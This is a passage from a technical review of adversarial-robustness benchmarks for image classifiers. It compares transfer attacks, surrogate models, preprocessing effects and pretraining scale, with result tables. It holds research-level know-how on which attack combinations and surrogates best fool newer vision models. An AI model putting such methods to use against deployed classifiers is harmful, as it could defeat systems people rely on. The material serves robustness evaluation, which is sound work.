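- TIM smooths the gradient with a 15-pixel filter, which approximates averaging over shifted copies.
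- SI-NI-FGSM averages over five copies with scaled-down pixel values, and computes the gradient slightly ahead, where momentum is about to carry the picture.
- VMI-FGSM samples ten nearby pictures at each step and uses their gradients to correct the direction of the next one.

For each attack, the team made adversarial images on every model, tested them on all the others, and plotted the success rates as a heatmap. Under all five attacks, ViTs resisted transferred images better than the other ordinary models, and ConvNeXts were the best surrogates. Images transferred less well between convolutional networks and transformers than between similar architectures. With VMI-FGSM, transformers as a group were also more resistant than convolutional networks. The surrogates include 17 convolutional networks and 19 transformers, so this advantage probably doesn't come from testing transformers mostly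 on images made with convolutional networks.

Mahmood and colleagues had seen a similar imbalance at about 16/255, where 11.8% of images made on BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L/16 and 34.3% of images made on ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-50x1.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ConvNeXt works well as a surrogate because its gradients carry information from both kinds of architecture, which is plausible given its mixed design. A study that uses only a ResNet surrogate may therefore overstate how well a transformer resists transfer.

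*RobustART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021), an earlier benchmark, gives some support to the idea that mixed designs make good surrogates. It trained 49 architectures on ImageNet-1K, none with more than about 200 million parameters, and tested transfer between them using FGSM at 8/255. Swin and ViTAE, a transformer with built-in convolutions, were stronger surrogates than the other transformers and better at resisting adversarial images made on all the other families. Yet Swin was less robust than the plain ViT under white-box attacks, so its resistance to transfer can't simply reflect a wide margin. Low alignment would explain this resistance, but it would normally also make Swin a poor surrogate, so alignment alone doesn't account for the pattern.

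ARES-Bench reports much less about pretraining. Its heatmaps include both members of every pair, but Liu and colleagues don't compare the two when they discuss the heatmaps in the main text and appendix, and they don't compare sizes within a family either. The paper has no table of transfer rates, so it states no figure for how much ImageNet-21K or a larger model changes transfer resistance. The closest evidence it discusses comes from white-box attacks.

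### Robustness curves

Liu and colleagues present the white-box results as robustness curves, which plot accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget. To draw one, the tester finds, for each picture i, the smallest budget ε_i at which the attack succeeds. The height of the curve at any budget is then

accuracy(ε) = share of pictures with ε_i > ε.

A picture that the model mislabels without any attack has ε_i = 0. The curve therefore starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows.

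Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) had already used these curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully describe how a model behaves. In their experiments, some defences changed rank when the budget changed. For attacks that run at a fixed budget, they found ε_i by binary search, lowering the budget when the attack succeeded and raising it when the attack failed. The search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. One-step attacks can violate this assumption because a larger step sometimes overshoots.

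*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. An attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed, so a curve that levels off above zero suggests the attack is faulty.

In ARES-Bench, Swin-B has a clean accuracy of 83.4%, about eight points above the 75.2% of the ViT-L trained only on ImageNet-1K. Swin-B's accuracy then drops faster as the attack budget grows, and ViT is the most resistant architecture at larger budgets. A test at a very small budget would therefore favour Swin-B and a test at a larger one would favour ViT-L, which is why it is useful to plot accuracy across a range of budgets.

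Liu and colleagues use this to explain why Tang and colleagues had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues had found no difference. Tang and colleagues used budgets of 0.5/255, 2/255 and 8/255. Mahmood and colleagues used about 16/255 on ImageNet, where white-box PGD brought all seven of their models to 0% accuracy, so that attack couldn't have revealed a difference.

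Tang and colleagues instead attributed the conflicts in the literature to differences in training. Developers usually train transformers with heavy data augmentation (random alterations to the training pictures), and many studies compare them with convolutional networks trained without it. Both explanations seem partly right. In Tang and colleagues' results, DeiT transformers beat ResNeXts, a variant of ResNet, under PGD at 0.5/255 and lost to them at 2/255. The models and their training were the same at both budgets, so the budget alone can reverse a ranking. However, this doesn't show that models with different training can be compared fairly, either at a single budget or along a whole curve.

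Liu and colleagues did not apply their own remedy to transfer, where every heatmap uses 8/255. Curves would be especially informative there. Write W(ε) for a target's accuracy under a white-box attack and T(ε) for its accuracy on transferred images. With A for the alignment, the linear account gives

T(ε) ≈ W(A · ε).

In other words, the transfer curve is the white-box curve stretched sideways. If a white-box attack fools half the pictures at 0.5/255 and a transfer attack needs 10/255 to do the same, then A is about 0.05. If pretraining moved T to the right while leaving W where it was, the likely cause would be lower alignment with the surrogate. If it moved both by the same factor, the model would have become more robust. A single transfer rate at 8/255 can't separate the two cases. (The real relation is messier, because A varies between pictures and changes during the attack.)

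More recent work hasn't settled on curves either. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that they should be the main tool for evaluating robustness, but Wang and colleagues fixed ε at 16/255 in their 2026 transfer benchmark.

### What pretraining and size did to the white-box curves

Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved the robustness curves of the ConvNeXts and ViTs but worsened those of the Swins. The pretrained ViT-L was the most robust model without adversarial training. Model size made little difference within families, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the curves all being so low that they lie close together.

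Even where white-box accuracy is low, differences between the curves at small budgets could carry over to transferred images. If A is 0.05, a transfer attack at 8/255 corresponds to a white-box attack at 0.4/255, where ordinary models still have some accuracy. If the differences do carry over, ImageNet-21K pretraining should help ViT and ConvNeXt resist transfer attacks and make Swin more vulnerable. But pretraining may also change how well a target aligns with ImageNet-1K surrogates, so Swin could lose white-box robustness and still become harder to fool with transferred images.

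Liu and colleagues suggest that extra pretraining data helps ViT because its architecture builds in few assumptions about images, and more data keeps it from learning spurious features. This doesn't fit ConvNeXt, which also improved even though it is convolutional and builds in stronger assumptions. The paper is also inconsistent about self-supervised training. The main text reports that a method named MAE made ViTs less robust to white-box attacks, but the appendix reports that it made them more robust. The curves lie close together, which can make even the direction of a small effect hard to read.

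Tang and colleagues tested ImageNet-21K pretraining under tighter control, training a few architectures with and without it while keeping all other training settings the same. Their main adversarial score is the share of images on which all nine attacks fail. Pretraining lowered this score for both convolutional networks and ViTs, which contradicts the ARES-Bench result for ViTs.

Nearly all of the difference must come from the smallest budget, at least for ViT-B/16. Without pretraining, that model scored 22.3% at 0.5/255, 0.06% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, so its score could hardly drop any further at the two larger budgets.

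In ARES-Bench, robustness also rose with model size in most families when training settings matched, with exceptions among lightweight networks. The EfficientNets became less robust to pixel-limited attacks as they grew, perhaps because the larger ones take larger input images. These results show no consistent effect of either extra pretraining data or model size on adversarial robustness below 300 million parameters.

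### Natural shifts, where pretraining clearly helps

Images that differ from ImageNet in ordinary ways give a much clearer result. ARES-Bench scores every model on ten datasets. Three are standard ImageNet test sets or close relatives, and the other seven contain unusual viewpoints, sketches, artworks, blurred or noisy images, and similar variations. The table gives accuracy on the ImageNet validation set and the average score over all ten datasets, in percent.

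| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy, ImageNet-1K only | Clean accuracy, with ImageNet-21K | Average, ImageNet-1K only | Average, with ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 48 million | 83.2 | 84.6 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84 million | 83.8 | 85.8 | 49.3 | 55.7 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 189 million | 84.3 | 86.6 | 51.0 | 57.4 |
| ViT-S | 21 million | 74.4 | 81.4 | 34.0 | 44.6 |
| ViT-B | 83 million | 75.8 | 84.6 | 35.8 | 51.9 |
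| ViT-L | 290 million | 75.2 | 85.8 | 35.4 | 57.4 |
| Swin-S | 47 million | 83.2 | 83.3 | 45.8 | 50.3 |
| Swin-B | 84 million | 83.4 | 85.1 | 46.7 | 53.3 |

All eight models gain from extra pretraining data, by 4.5 to 22 points. For ViT-B, the average rises from 35.8 to 51.9, or from 19.9 to 38.7 when the three standard test sets are excluded. Higher clean accuracy can't fully explain the gains, because Swin-S improves by only 0.1 points on clean pictures but by 4.5 on the average.

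Increasing model size helps more with extra pretraining data, as it did in the Google study's tests on unaltered photographs. Going from ViT-S to ViT-L adds 1.4 points to the average with ImageNet-1K alone and 12.8 points with ImageNet-21K. For ConvNeXt, the same step adds 3.3 and 5.2 points.

The ViT rows probably exaggerate the effect of extra data, because the ImageNet-1K versions are weak. ViT-L's clean accuracy of 75.2% is slightly below the 75.9% of an ordinary ResNet-50. MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image, raises ViT-B's average to 48.1 and ViT-L's to 53.6 without using any images beyond ImageNet-1K. These gains are about three-quarters of those from ImageNet-21K for ViT-B and more than four-fifths for ViT-L. The ConvNeXt and Swin pairs start from much stronger baselines, so their gains of roughly 4 to 7 points probably better reflect the effect of the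 extra images.

Tang and colleagues found the same benefit with matched training. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabels them, pretraining on ImageNet-21K raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 3.8% to 23.1% and ResNet-50's from 2.1% to 8.1%. So in their experiments, the extra pretraining improved accuracy on natural shifts but made models less robust to adversarial attack.

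The two results are compatible. More varied training pictures teach a model what a school bus looks like from above or in a drawing, which helps it classify pictures a camera or an artist might produce. An attacker searches for the pixel changes that raise the loss fastest. Those changes rarely occur in photographs, so training on more photographs doesn't necessarily make the model less sensitive to them. High accuracy on ImageNet-A is also weak evidence of transfer resistance. Its pictures are a little like a transfer attack in that they all fool one particular model, but nobody computed them from that model's gradient.

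### Differences in training between the pairs

The pairs in ARES-Bench are mostly checkpoints that other developers released, so the two models in a pair can differ in augmentation, optimiser or training length as well as in data. These differences can have large effects.

Tang and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1K twice, once with the plain settings they used for all architectures and once with a recipe designed for transformers. The transformer recipe raised clean accuracy from 66.7% to 75.1% and the score on ImageNet-C, a set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, from 30.0 to 41.5. The share of pictures classified correctly under all nine attacks at 0.5/255 fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. The model did better on natural shifts and worse under attack, as with ImageNet-21K pretraining, although the transformer recipe added no training pictures.

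Individual training settings also affect robustness. Label smoothing trains a model toward slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. It raised the PGD score of an MLP-Mixer (a patch-based network without attention) from 0.2% to 8.3% at 2/255. Changing the optimiser raised a small MobileNetV3's PGD score from 11.4% to 21.6%. These effects are large enough that a moderate difference between two released checkpoints could come entirely from their training recipes. Training recipes are less likely to explain the natural-shift gains, which appear in all eight pairs and again in Tang and colleagues' controlled experiment.

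### The distance to foundation scale

Applying ARES-Bench's results to a billion-parameter classifier pretrained on two billion web images means extrapolating a long way in both model size and amount of data. Such a classifier has more than three times as many parameters as the benchmark's ViT-L, and its pretraining set has about 140 times as many images as ImageNet-21K.

Some evidence suggests that the trend changes as pretraining data grows. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared models pretrained on ImageNet-21K and found that, on most of their tests, enlarging ViTs improved robustness no more than enlarging ResNets did. They concluded that 14 million images were too few for ViTs to show better scaling. If so, a weak effect of size in ARES-Bench could partly reflect the limited data, and a billion-parameter ViT with web-scale pretraining might behave differently.

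The kind of pretraining data also changes. ImageNet-21K comes from the same labelled collection as ImageNet-1K, so an ordinary surrogate and an ImageNet-21K target have learned from closely related pictures and similar labels. A target that learned from web captions has less in common with that surrogate, which could lower their alignment, and therefore the attack success rate, without making the target more robust.

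## TA-Bench: stronger attacks on newer and larger targets

The largest paired target in ARES-Bench had 290 million parameters, and each of the benchmark's attacks added only a few refinements to I-FGSM. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, built a benchmark called TA-Bench with stronger attacks and some larger targets. It implements more than 30 attacks and covers 25 ImageNet classifiers, the largest with about 480 million parameters. (This is the same team that tracked the gradients of paired VGG-19 networks as they drifted apart.)

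Ten of the classifiers serve as surrogates. ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3 are conventional convolutional networks, and EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B are newer ones. ViT-B, DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B are transformers, and Mixer-B is an MLP-Mixer. VGG-19 has about 144 million parameters, and the others have fewer than 90 million each. For each surrogate, the team measured how accurate the other nine (the main targets) and the 15 remaining classifiers were under attack.

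The test set is 5,000 ImageNet validation images that the main models all label correctly, so accuracy on the main targets starts at 100%. The perturbation budget is ε = 8/255, and the attacks take 100 steps of 1/255. The attacker knows what data the target was trained on but not its architecture, weights or preprocessing. For targets with extra pretraining, the surrogate may share only the final training on ImageNet-1K.

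### The combined attack

Papers that propose a new transfer attack often compare it with plain I-FGSM or with momentum alone. Li and colleagues instead searched over combinations of existing additions and chose the one that left the lowest mean accuracy across all ten surrogates. They named it UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, after its parts:

- UN (uniform noise) adds a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
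- DP (dropping patches) divides the current perturbation into 16 × 16 patches and removes a random half of them, which discourages perturbations that only work as a whole.
- DI² (diverse inputs) randomly resizes the picture and pads it.
- TI (translation invariance) shifts the picture by up to three pixels in each direction. ARES-Bench approximated this by smoothing the gradient, but real shifts work better.
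- PI (pre-gradient guided momentum) keeps a running total of gradients and computes each new gradient slightly ahead, in the direction of the previous one. The older Nesterov version, NI, looks ahead along the running total instead.
- FGSM is the sign step from the basic attack.

(In Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, "PI-FGSM" means an unrelated patch-wise attack.)

The attack applies the noise, missing patches, resizing and shifts only to the copy of the picture it uses to compute the gradient. It uses one altered copy per step, so each step takes about as much compute as a step of I-FGSM. Over 100 steps, the perturbation still has to work under many different alterations.

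Averaged over the ten surrogates, I-FGSM leaves the main targets with 91.6% accuracy. Adding noise alone lowers this to 89.3%, PI alone to 87.6%, and the full combination to 42.4%. Most of the reduction must therefore come from dropping patches, resizing and shifting, or from how the parts work together. Replacing PI with ordinary momentum changes the result by only 0.04 points. Zhao and colleagues also found that resizing and padding beat four other ways of altering the image when each method used the same number of copies, and that shifting often came second.

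Adding more alterations doesn't always strengthen the attack. Mean accuracy rose to about 43% when the team also scaled down the pixel values, and to 44% when they mixed in other pictures as well. They suggest that so many changes at once make an image too unlike what the surrogate has learned to recognise.

TA-Bench also offers a simpler explanation for the strength of VMI-FGSM, one of the ARES-Bench attacks. Li and colleagues compared its correction step, variance tuning, with plain averaging over noisy copies, using the same number of gradient computations. Plain averaging lowered the targets' accuracy more, so most of the benefit of variance tuning probably comes from averaging.

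### How much resistance was a weak attack

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the nine main targets have a mean accuracy of 87.79% under I-FGSM and 35.70% under the combined attack. The targets, images and budget are the same, so the 52-point difference comes from the attack. At ε = 16/255, the figures are 77.0% and 15.3%.

TA-Bench's I-FGSM baseline could probably have been somewhat stronger with fewer steps. It ran for 100, and in Wang and colleagues' results even a ten-step attack transferred worse than a one-step attack. But a shorter run would probably not have closed much of the 52-point gap.

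A weak attack can also distort comparisons between targets. The next table gives accuracy under attack, in percent, for four combinations of attack and surrogate. GAPF trains a separate network to produce a perturbation in one pass. SGM, the skip gradient method, gives more weight to gradients that flow through a network's shortcut connections. Here the team used it together with the combined attack.

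| Target | Parameters | GAPF on ResNet-152 | Combined on ResNet-152 | Combined with SGM on ResNet-50 | Combined with SGM on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 7.2 | 3.1 | – | 30.0 |
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 6.2 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 28.3 |
| Inception v3 | 24 million | 14.6 | 10.2 | 7.9 | 36.4 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 54 million | 47.1 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 37.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 59.8 | 29.2 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
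| ViT-B | 86 million | 85.8 | 49.5 | 48.3 | – |
| DeiT-B | 86 million | 86.1 | 48.5 | 47.6 | 28.8 |
| BEiT-B | 86 million | 72.8 | 35.1 | 36.8 | 15.6 |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 80.3 | 50.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Mixer-B | 60 million | 69.3 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 25.9 |

With the same surrogate, GAPF is about as strong as the combined attack against the three conventional networks but much weaker against the four transformers. It leaves the transformers' accuracy at 73% to 86%, compared with 35% to 50% for the combined attack. A researcher who chose GAPF because it did well on VGG-19 would overestimate how hard transformers are to fool.

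Parameter count doesn't explain the ranking. VGG-19 is the largest of the ten models, and adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fool it almost every time. ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture but differ in training, and BEiT-B is about 11 points less accurate than the other two under the ResNet-50 attack. DeiT-B was trained on ImageNet-1K alone, while the usual versions of ViT-B and BEiT-B were pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The extra data showed no visible benefit in this comparison.

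Some of the resistance of newer models doesn't depend on the surrogate. *BlackboxBench*, a 2023 benchmark, includes attacks that estimate a useful perturbation from the target's outputs on many test images. Most of these attacks use no surrogate, so gradient alignment doesn't affect them. *BlackboxBench* reports that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B generally required more queries per successful attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. ConvNeXt-T has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 and a fifth as many as VGG-19, so size doesn't explain this advantage. White-box attacks still fooled all the newer models the benchmark tested.

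### Preprocessing and image resolution

A deployed classifier rarely receives an image as the attacker made it. A typical ResNet-50 service first resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels, then crops out the central 224 by 224. Many earlier studies skipped these steps and fed the adversarial image directly to the target. Zhao and colleagues skipped them because they counted preprocessing as a defence.

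TA-Bench applies each target's standard preprocessing and assumes that the attacker doesn't know which preprocessing is used. For I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50, this raises the targets' mean accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. The attack's success rate therefore falls from 13.8% to 12.2%, a reduction of about an eighth.

Resizing weakens a perturbation by blending neighbouring pixels. Suppose a perturbation changes four neighbouring pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 grey levels. If the target halves the picture's width by averaging pairs of pixels, the changes cancel completely. Changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 would survive at full strength. Enlarging a picture cancels less of the perturbation, but it blurs and stretches the pattern, which then lines up differently with the target's filters or patches.

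The effect can be far larger than in TA-Bench. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which proposed random resizing as a defence, reported that enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels on each side destroyed the transferability of the adversarial images it tested. TA-Bench's figure may be smaller partly because the only I-FGSM images that could stop working were those that already fooled a different architecture, and these probably depend less on the exact position of each pixel.

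Attackers responded by adding random resizing, the DI² step, to the attack itself. Jiang and Chen (2026) note in *The Scissors Effect* that such defences are part of why the step became so widespread. DI² usually changes the scale only modestly, so it helps less against a target that enlarges the image two or three times.

### Fifteen further targets

Five of the 15 further targets are conventional convolutional networks: MobileNet V2 (3.5 million parameters), DenseNet-161, ResNeXt-101, SENet-154 and RepVGG-B3. The other ten are newer, and nine have about 200 million parameters or more. The team took its models from timm, an open collection that offers several versions of most of them. The paper doesn't specify which versions were used, so the next table lists the usual options.

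| Target | Parameters | Pretraining data beyond ImageNet-1K | Input width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-L2 | 480 million | 300 million unlabelled images (Google's JFT) | 475 or 800 |
| EVA02-L | 305 million | 38 million public images, or ImageNet-21K | 448 |
| EVA-L | 304 million | ImageNet-21K | 196 or 336 |
| BEiT-L | 304 million | ImageNet-21K | 224 to 512 |
| ViT-L | 304 million | ImageNet-21K | 224 or 384 |
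| DeiT-L | 304 million | None, or ImageNet-21K | 224 or 384 |
| MaxViT-L | 212 million | None, or ImageNet-21K | 224 to 512 |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 198 million | None, or ImageNet-21K | 224 or 384 |
| Swin V2-L | 197 million | ImageNet-21K | 256 or 384 |
| CAFormer-B36 | 99 million | None, or ImageNet-21K | 224 or 384 |

None of these is a foundation-scale classifier. EfficientNet-L2 comes closest, with about half a billion parameters and web-scale training data. Its developers used an earlier model to label the JFT images, then trained EfficientNet-L2 on those labeled images and ImageNet. EVA-L and EVA02-L are indirectly linked to web-scale data because they were pretrained to reproduce the features of a CLIP model.

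The next table shows mean accuracy under attack in percent for each surrogate.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM, nine main targets | Combined attack, nine main targets | Combined attack, 15 further targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.8 | 35.7 | 52.4 |
| VGG-19 | 91.2 | 48.3 | 57.1 |
| Inception v3 | 93.7 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 95.5 | 53.0 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.3 | 33.6 | 42.5 |
| ViT-B | 90.3 | 32.7 | 42.1 |
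| DeiT-B | 90.3 | 36.6 | 48.9 |
| BEiT-B | 89.6 | 33.7 | 42.3 |
| Swin-B | 94.8 | 45.2 | 48.7 |
| Mixer-B | 94.4 | 46.6 | 67.4 |

All ten surrogates do worse against the 15 further targets. The targets' mean accuracy under attack rises from 42.4% to 52.7%, and the gap ranges from 2.5 points for EfficientNetV2-M to 21 points for Mixer-B. Under I-FGSM the gap is only 1.8 points, because that attack is too weak to reveal much about either group of targets.

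Li and colleagues chose test images that the main models label correctly, but some of the 15 models may mislabel a few of these images even without an attack. This can't matter much, because one of the least successful attacks left the 15 with an average accuracy of 98.7%, so their accuracy on clean images must be near 100%.

### Choosing a surrogate

ResNet-50 is the best of the ten surrogates against the main targets with I-FGSM, but ViT-B is slightly better with the combined attack. Against the 15 further targets, ViT-B is about ten points better than ResNet-50, and BEiT-B and ConvNeXt-B are nearly as good as ViT-B. An attacker who follows the usual practice of making images on ResNet-50 therefore loses little against a conventional set of targets but much more against a newer one.

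A larger surrogate of the same kind doesn't fix this. Images made on ResNet-152 with the combined attack leave the nine main targets other than ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 34.3%, only slightly below the 35.7% from ResNet-50 images. Better training of the surrogate helps more, but mostly against the main targets. MoreBayesian fine-tunes ResNet-50 so that the attack can sample slightly different versions of the network as it runs. Images from the fine-tuned ResNet-50 leave the main targets with 27.1% accuracy, well below the 32.7% from an ordinary ViT-B. On the 15 further targets, the ViT-B images work better, leaving 42.1% accuracy compared with 47.1% for the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

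The lowest average accuracy on the 15 further targets is 30.81%, from LinBP with a ConvNeXt-B surrogate. LinBP runs the surrogate forwards as usual but treats the nonlinear units in the later layers as linear when it computes the gradient. Its effectiveness depends heavily on the surrogate. With EfficientNetV2-M as the surrogate, it makes the combined attack almost useless, leaving 93.9% accuracy. SGM on Swin-B comes close to the best result at 31.9%, so the advantage of newer surrogates doesn't depend on one method.

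On the main targets, LinBP on ConvNeXt-B leaves 18.8% accuracy. The best result, 18.6%, comes from DeiT-B with Naseer and colleagues' method of attacking the predictions from every layer, but that combination leaves 36.4% on the 15 further targets. The team tuned the settings of methods like these on separate images, using the main models as targets. This probably makes the results on the main targets slightly optimistic, and the 15 further targets are a fairer test.

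*BlackboxBench* tested whether attacks transfer better when the surrogate matches the target's architecture, using all 144 pairings of 12 models: three variants each of ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, the largest with about 300 million parameters. Images transferred considerably within every family. Across families, whether both models were convolutional networks or both were transformers was a poor guide, since transfer was high between the convolutional ConvNeXts and the transformer-based Swins. A better predictor was the similarity between perturbations made separately on the surrogate and the target. This supports the alignment account, but an attacker can't measure that similarity directly without access to the target.

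The surrogate's training also matters. DeiT-B, ViT-B and BEiT-B share an architecture, but attacks made on DeiT-B leave the 15 further targets with almost seven points more accuracy than attacks made on either of the other two. Extra pretraining data may explain the gap, since most of the large targets also have versions pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but the three models' training differs in other ways too.

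Adversarially training the surrogate changes which attack works best. *Defense That Attacks* found across 36 models that perturbations made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better. Jiang and Chen tested how random resizing interacts with this, using ε = 16/255 and four standard targets that are also among TA-Bench's main models: Inception v3, ViT-B, Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B. With momentum alone, images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the targets 44.0% of the time, and random resizing raised this to 58.6%. Images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled them 76.0% of the time, and random resizing lowered this to 65.7%.

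Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing always skews the gradient but also averages away noise. This helps an ordinary surrogate overall because its gradient is noisy, but mostly hurts an adversarially trained one, which has little noise to remove. They present this only as a possible explanation, and the effect largely disappeared on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

TA-Bench's results fit the same pattern. On the main targets at 8/255, the combined attack lowers accuracy by 52 points more than I-FGSM with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but by less than five points more with an adversarially trained one (43.0% accuracy, compared with 47.5% under I-FGSM). The ordinary surrogate is therefore stronger with the combined attack. At 16/255, the adversarially trained surrogate is stronger again, leaving 9.7% accuracy compared with 15.3% for the ordinary one. A tester who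 wants a strong attack therefore can't choose the attack, surrogate and budget separately.

### Do larger targets resist more?

The 15 further targets are larger on average than the main ones, and attacks from every surrogate succeed less often against them. The paper reports only averages over these 15 targets, one of which is tiny, so the results don't establish that size protects a classifier. EfficientNet-L2, for example, could be either robust or vulnerable given the same averages.

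The older and newer models can be roughly separated. Under SGM on ResNet-50, the 15 further targets keep an average accuracy of 49.9%. If the five conventional networks among them are as easy to fool as VGG-19 and Inception v3, which keep about 5%, then the ten newer models must average about 72%. The seven newer models among the main targets average only 40%.

This doesn't depend much on the guess of 5%. For the ten newer models to also average 40%, the five conventional networks would have to keep about 70% accuracy, which is implausible for networks so similar to ResNet-50. So the newer and mostly larger models in the second group probably resist ResNet-50 images better than base-size models do.

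Much of the advantage depends on the surrogate, however. Under SGM on ViT-B, average accuracy among the main targets is 32% for the conventional networks and 27% for the newer, base-size models. The 15 further targets average 39.8%, so if the conventional networks among them also keep about 32%, the ten newer ones average about 44%. Their advantage over the base-size models is then about 17 points, down from about 32 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Low alignment with ResNet-50 would explain this drop, whereas a wide margin should help against both surrogates.

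The best attack, LinBP on ConvNeXt-B, leaves the 15 targets with an average accuracy of 30.8%. Even if it fooled all five conventional networks every time, the ten newer models could average no more than 46%. An attacker with an 89-million-parameter surrogate therefore fools the newer models more than half the time on average, at half the perturbation budget common in transfer studies. Individual models could do much better than the average.

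Resolution could account for some of the remaining advantage. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, adversarial images made on a ViT-B fooled a 512-pixel ViT-L about 50 percentage points less often than a 224-pixel one. If three of the 15 targets gained that much accuracy, the average would rise by ten points, about the whole gap between the two groups of targets under the combined attack. The true effect is probably smaller, because the combined attack includes random resizing and the attacks in those tests didn't. But EfficientNet-L2 and EVA02-L take images at least twice as wide as 224 pixels, so both models could easily look more robust than they are.

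Size is also confounded with pretraining and age. Most of the large targets have versions with extra pretraining data, and several were trained partly by filling in masked parts of images. A fair test of size would compare ViT-B with ViT-L, or BEiT-B with BEiT-L, at the same resolution and with the same training. TA-Bench includes all four models and reports ViT-B and BEiT-B separately, but it includes the ViT-L and BEiT-L results only in the average.

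Li and colleagues also attacked three adversarially trained classifiers, which kept far higher accuracy than either group of ordinary targets.

### The targets that later studies use

TA-Bench's larger targets have not become standard. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) uses ten models, including ResNet-18, ResNet-101, two Inceptions, ViT and Swin. Its average success rates include the surrogate itself, which inflates them. With a ResNeXt-50 surrogate, for example, it reports an average of 28.2% for I-FGSM, but the average is 20.3% without the 99.4% on the surrogate. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) includes newer architectures such as MaxViT and LeViT, but only in base size or smaller.

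The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests more than a hundred attacks on eight undefended models: ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin. PiT and Visformer are transformers that borrow features from convolutional networks. The largest model is VGG-16, a 2014 design with 138 million parameters. The default surrogate is ResNet-50, which is also one of the eight targets, and all images are 224 pixels wide. An attack tuned to do well on these targets could still do poorly on larger ones, as the improved ResNet-50 did in TA-Bench.

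## Thirty-six models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images

The largest model in TA-Bench has about half a billion parameters. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters and fitted one trend to model size and pretraining data together. They shifted colours, laid masks over pictures, added noise and blur, and tested on artworks. They computed none of these changes on a surrogate, so these were not transfer attacks, and the study is only indirect evidence about them.

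Masks and colour shifts are not computed from any model's gradient, so these results can't measure how well a target aligns with a surrogate. They might indicate something about the target's margin, but even that inference is uncertain, because Tang and colleagues found that extra pretraining data made classifiers better on unusual photographs and worse under gradient-based attack.

### Six kinds of image change

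The team applied 24 alterations in six categories, with no limit on how far a pixel value could move:

- Colour: random changes to hue, saturation, contrast or brightness.
- Circle masks: a semi-transparent pattern of circles, modelled on the overlays in hCaptcha puzzles, at four opacities.
- Polygon masks: seven settings of a more flexible mask generator.
- New backgrounds: 2,055 objects cut out of their pictures and pasted onto black or onto cloudy random textures.
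- Corruptions: ImageNet-C, with 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities.
- Styles: ImageNet-R, with 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and similar renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

They measured attack success rate, averaged it within each category, and then averaged the six categories. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, they estimated the rate from the drop in accuracy between the clean and altered sets. On 19 alterations where they could compute both the actual rate and the estimate, the estimate was 3.1 points too low on average, because models label some images correctly only after they are altered.

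The next table gives attack success rates in percent for six of the models. SigLIP 2 is a Google model trained, like CLIP, to match pictures with captions. PaliGemma, also from Google, joins a SigLIP image encoder to a language model, and the team added a classification layer to it. The parameter counts come from the paper.

| Model | Parameters | Training images | Colour | Circle masks | Polygon masks | Backgrounds | Corruptions | Styles | Average |
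|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 7.4 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 19.7 | 39.3 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 3.2 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 29.7 | 16.8 |
| CLIP ViT-H | 986 million | 5 billion | 5.5 | 47.3 | 39.6 | 17.2 | 20.3 | 6.9 | 22.8 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400 | 1.14 billion | 22 billion | 3.6 | 35.9 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 15.6 |
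| PaliGemma | 2.92 billion | 22 billion | 7.5 | 66.7 | 51.1 | 19.5 | 32.2 | 15.1 | 32.0 |
| DINOv2-G | 1.14 billion | 142 million | 1.9 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 10.3 |

(The 22 billion figure probably counts captions as well as images. Google has described the dataset, WebLI, as 10 billion images with 12 billion captions. On a logarithmic scale the difference is small.)

### One trend at a time, then both

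Zimmerli and colleagues first fitted the average attack success rate (ASR) to each quantity separately:

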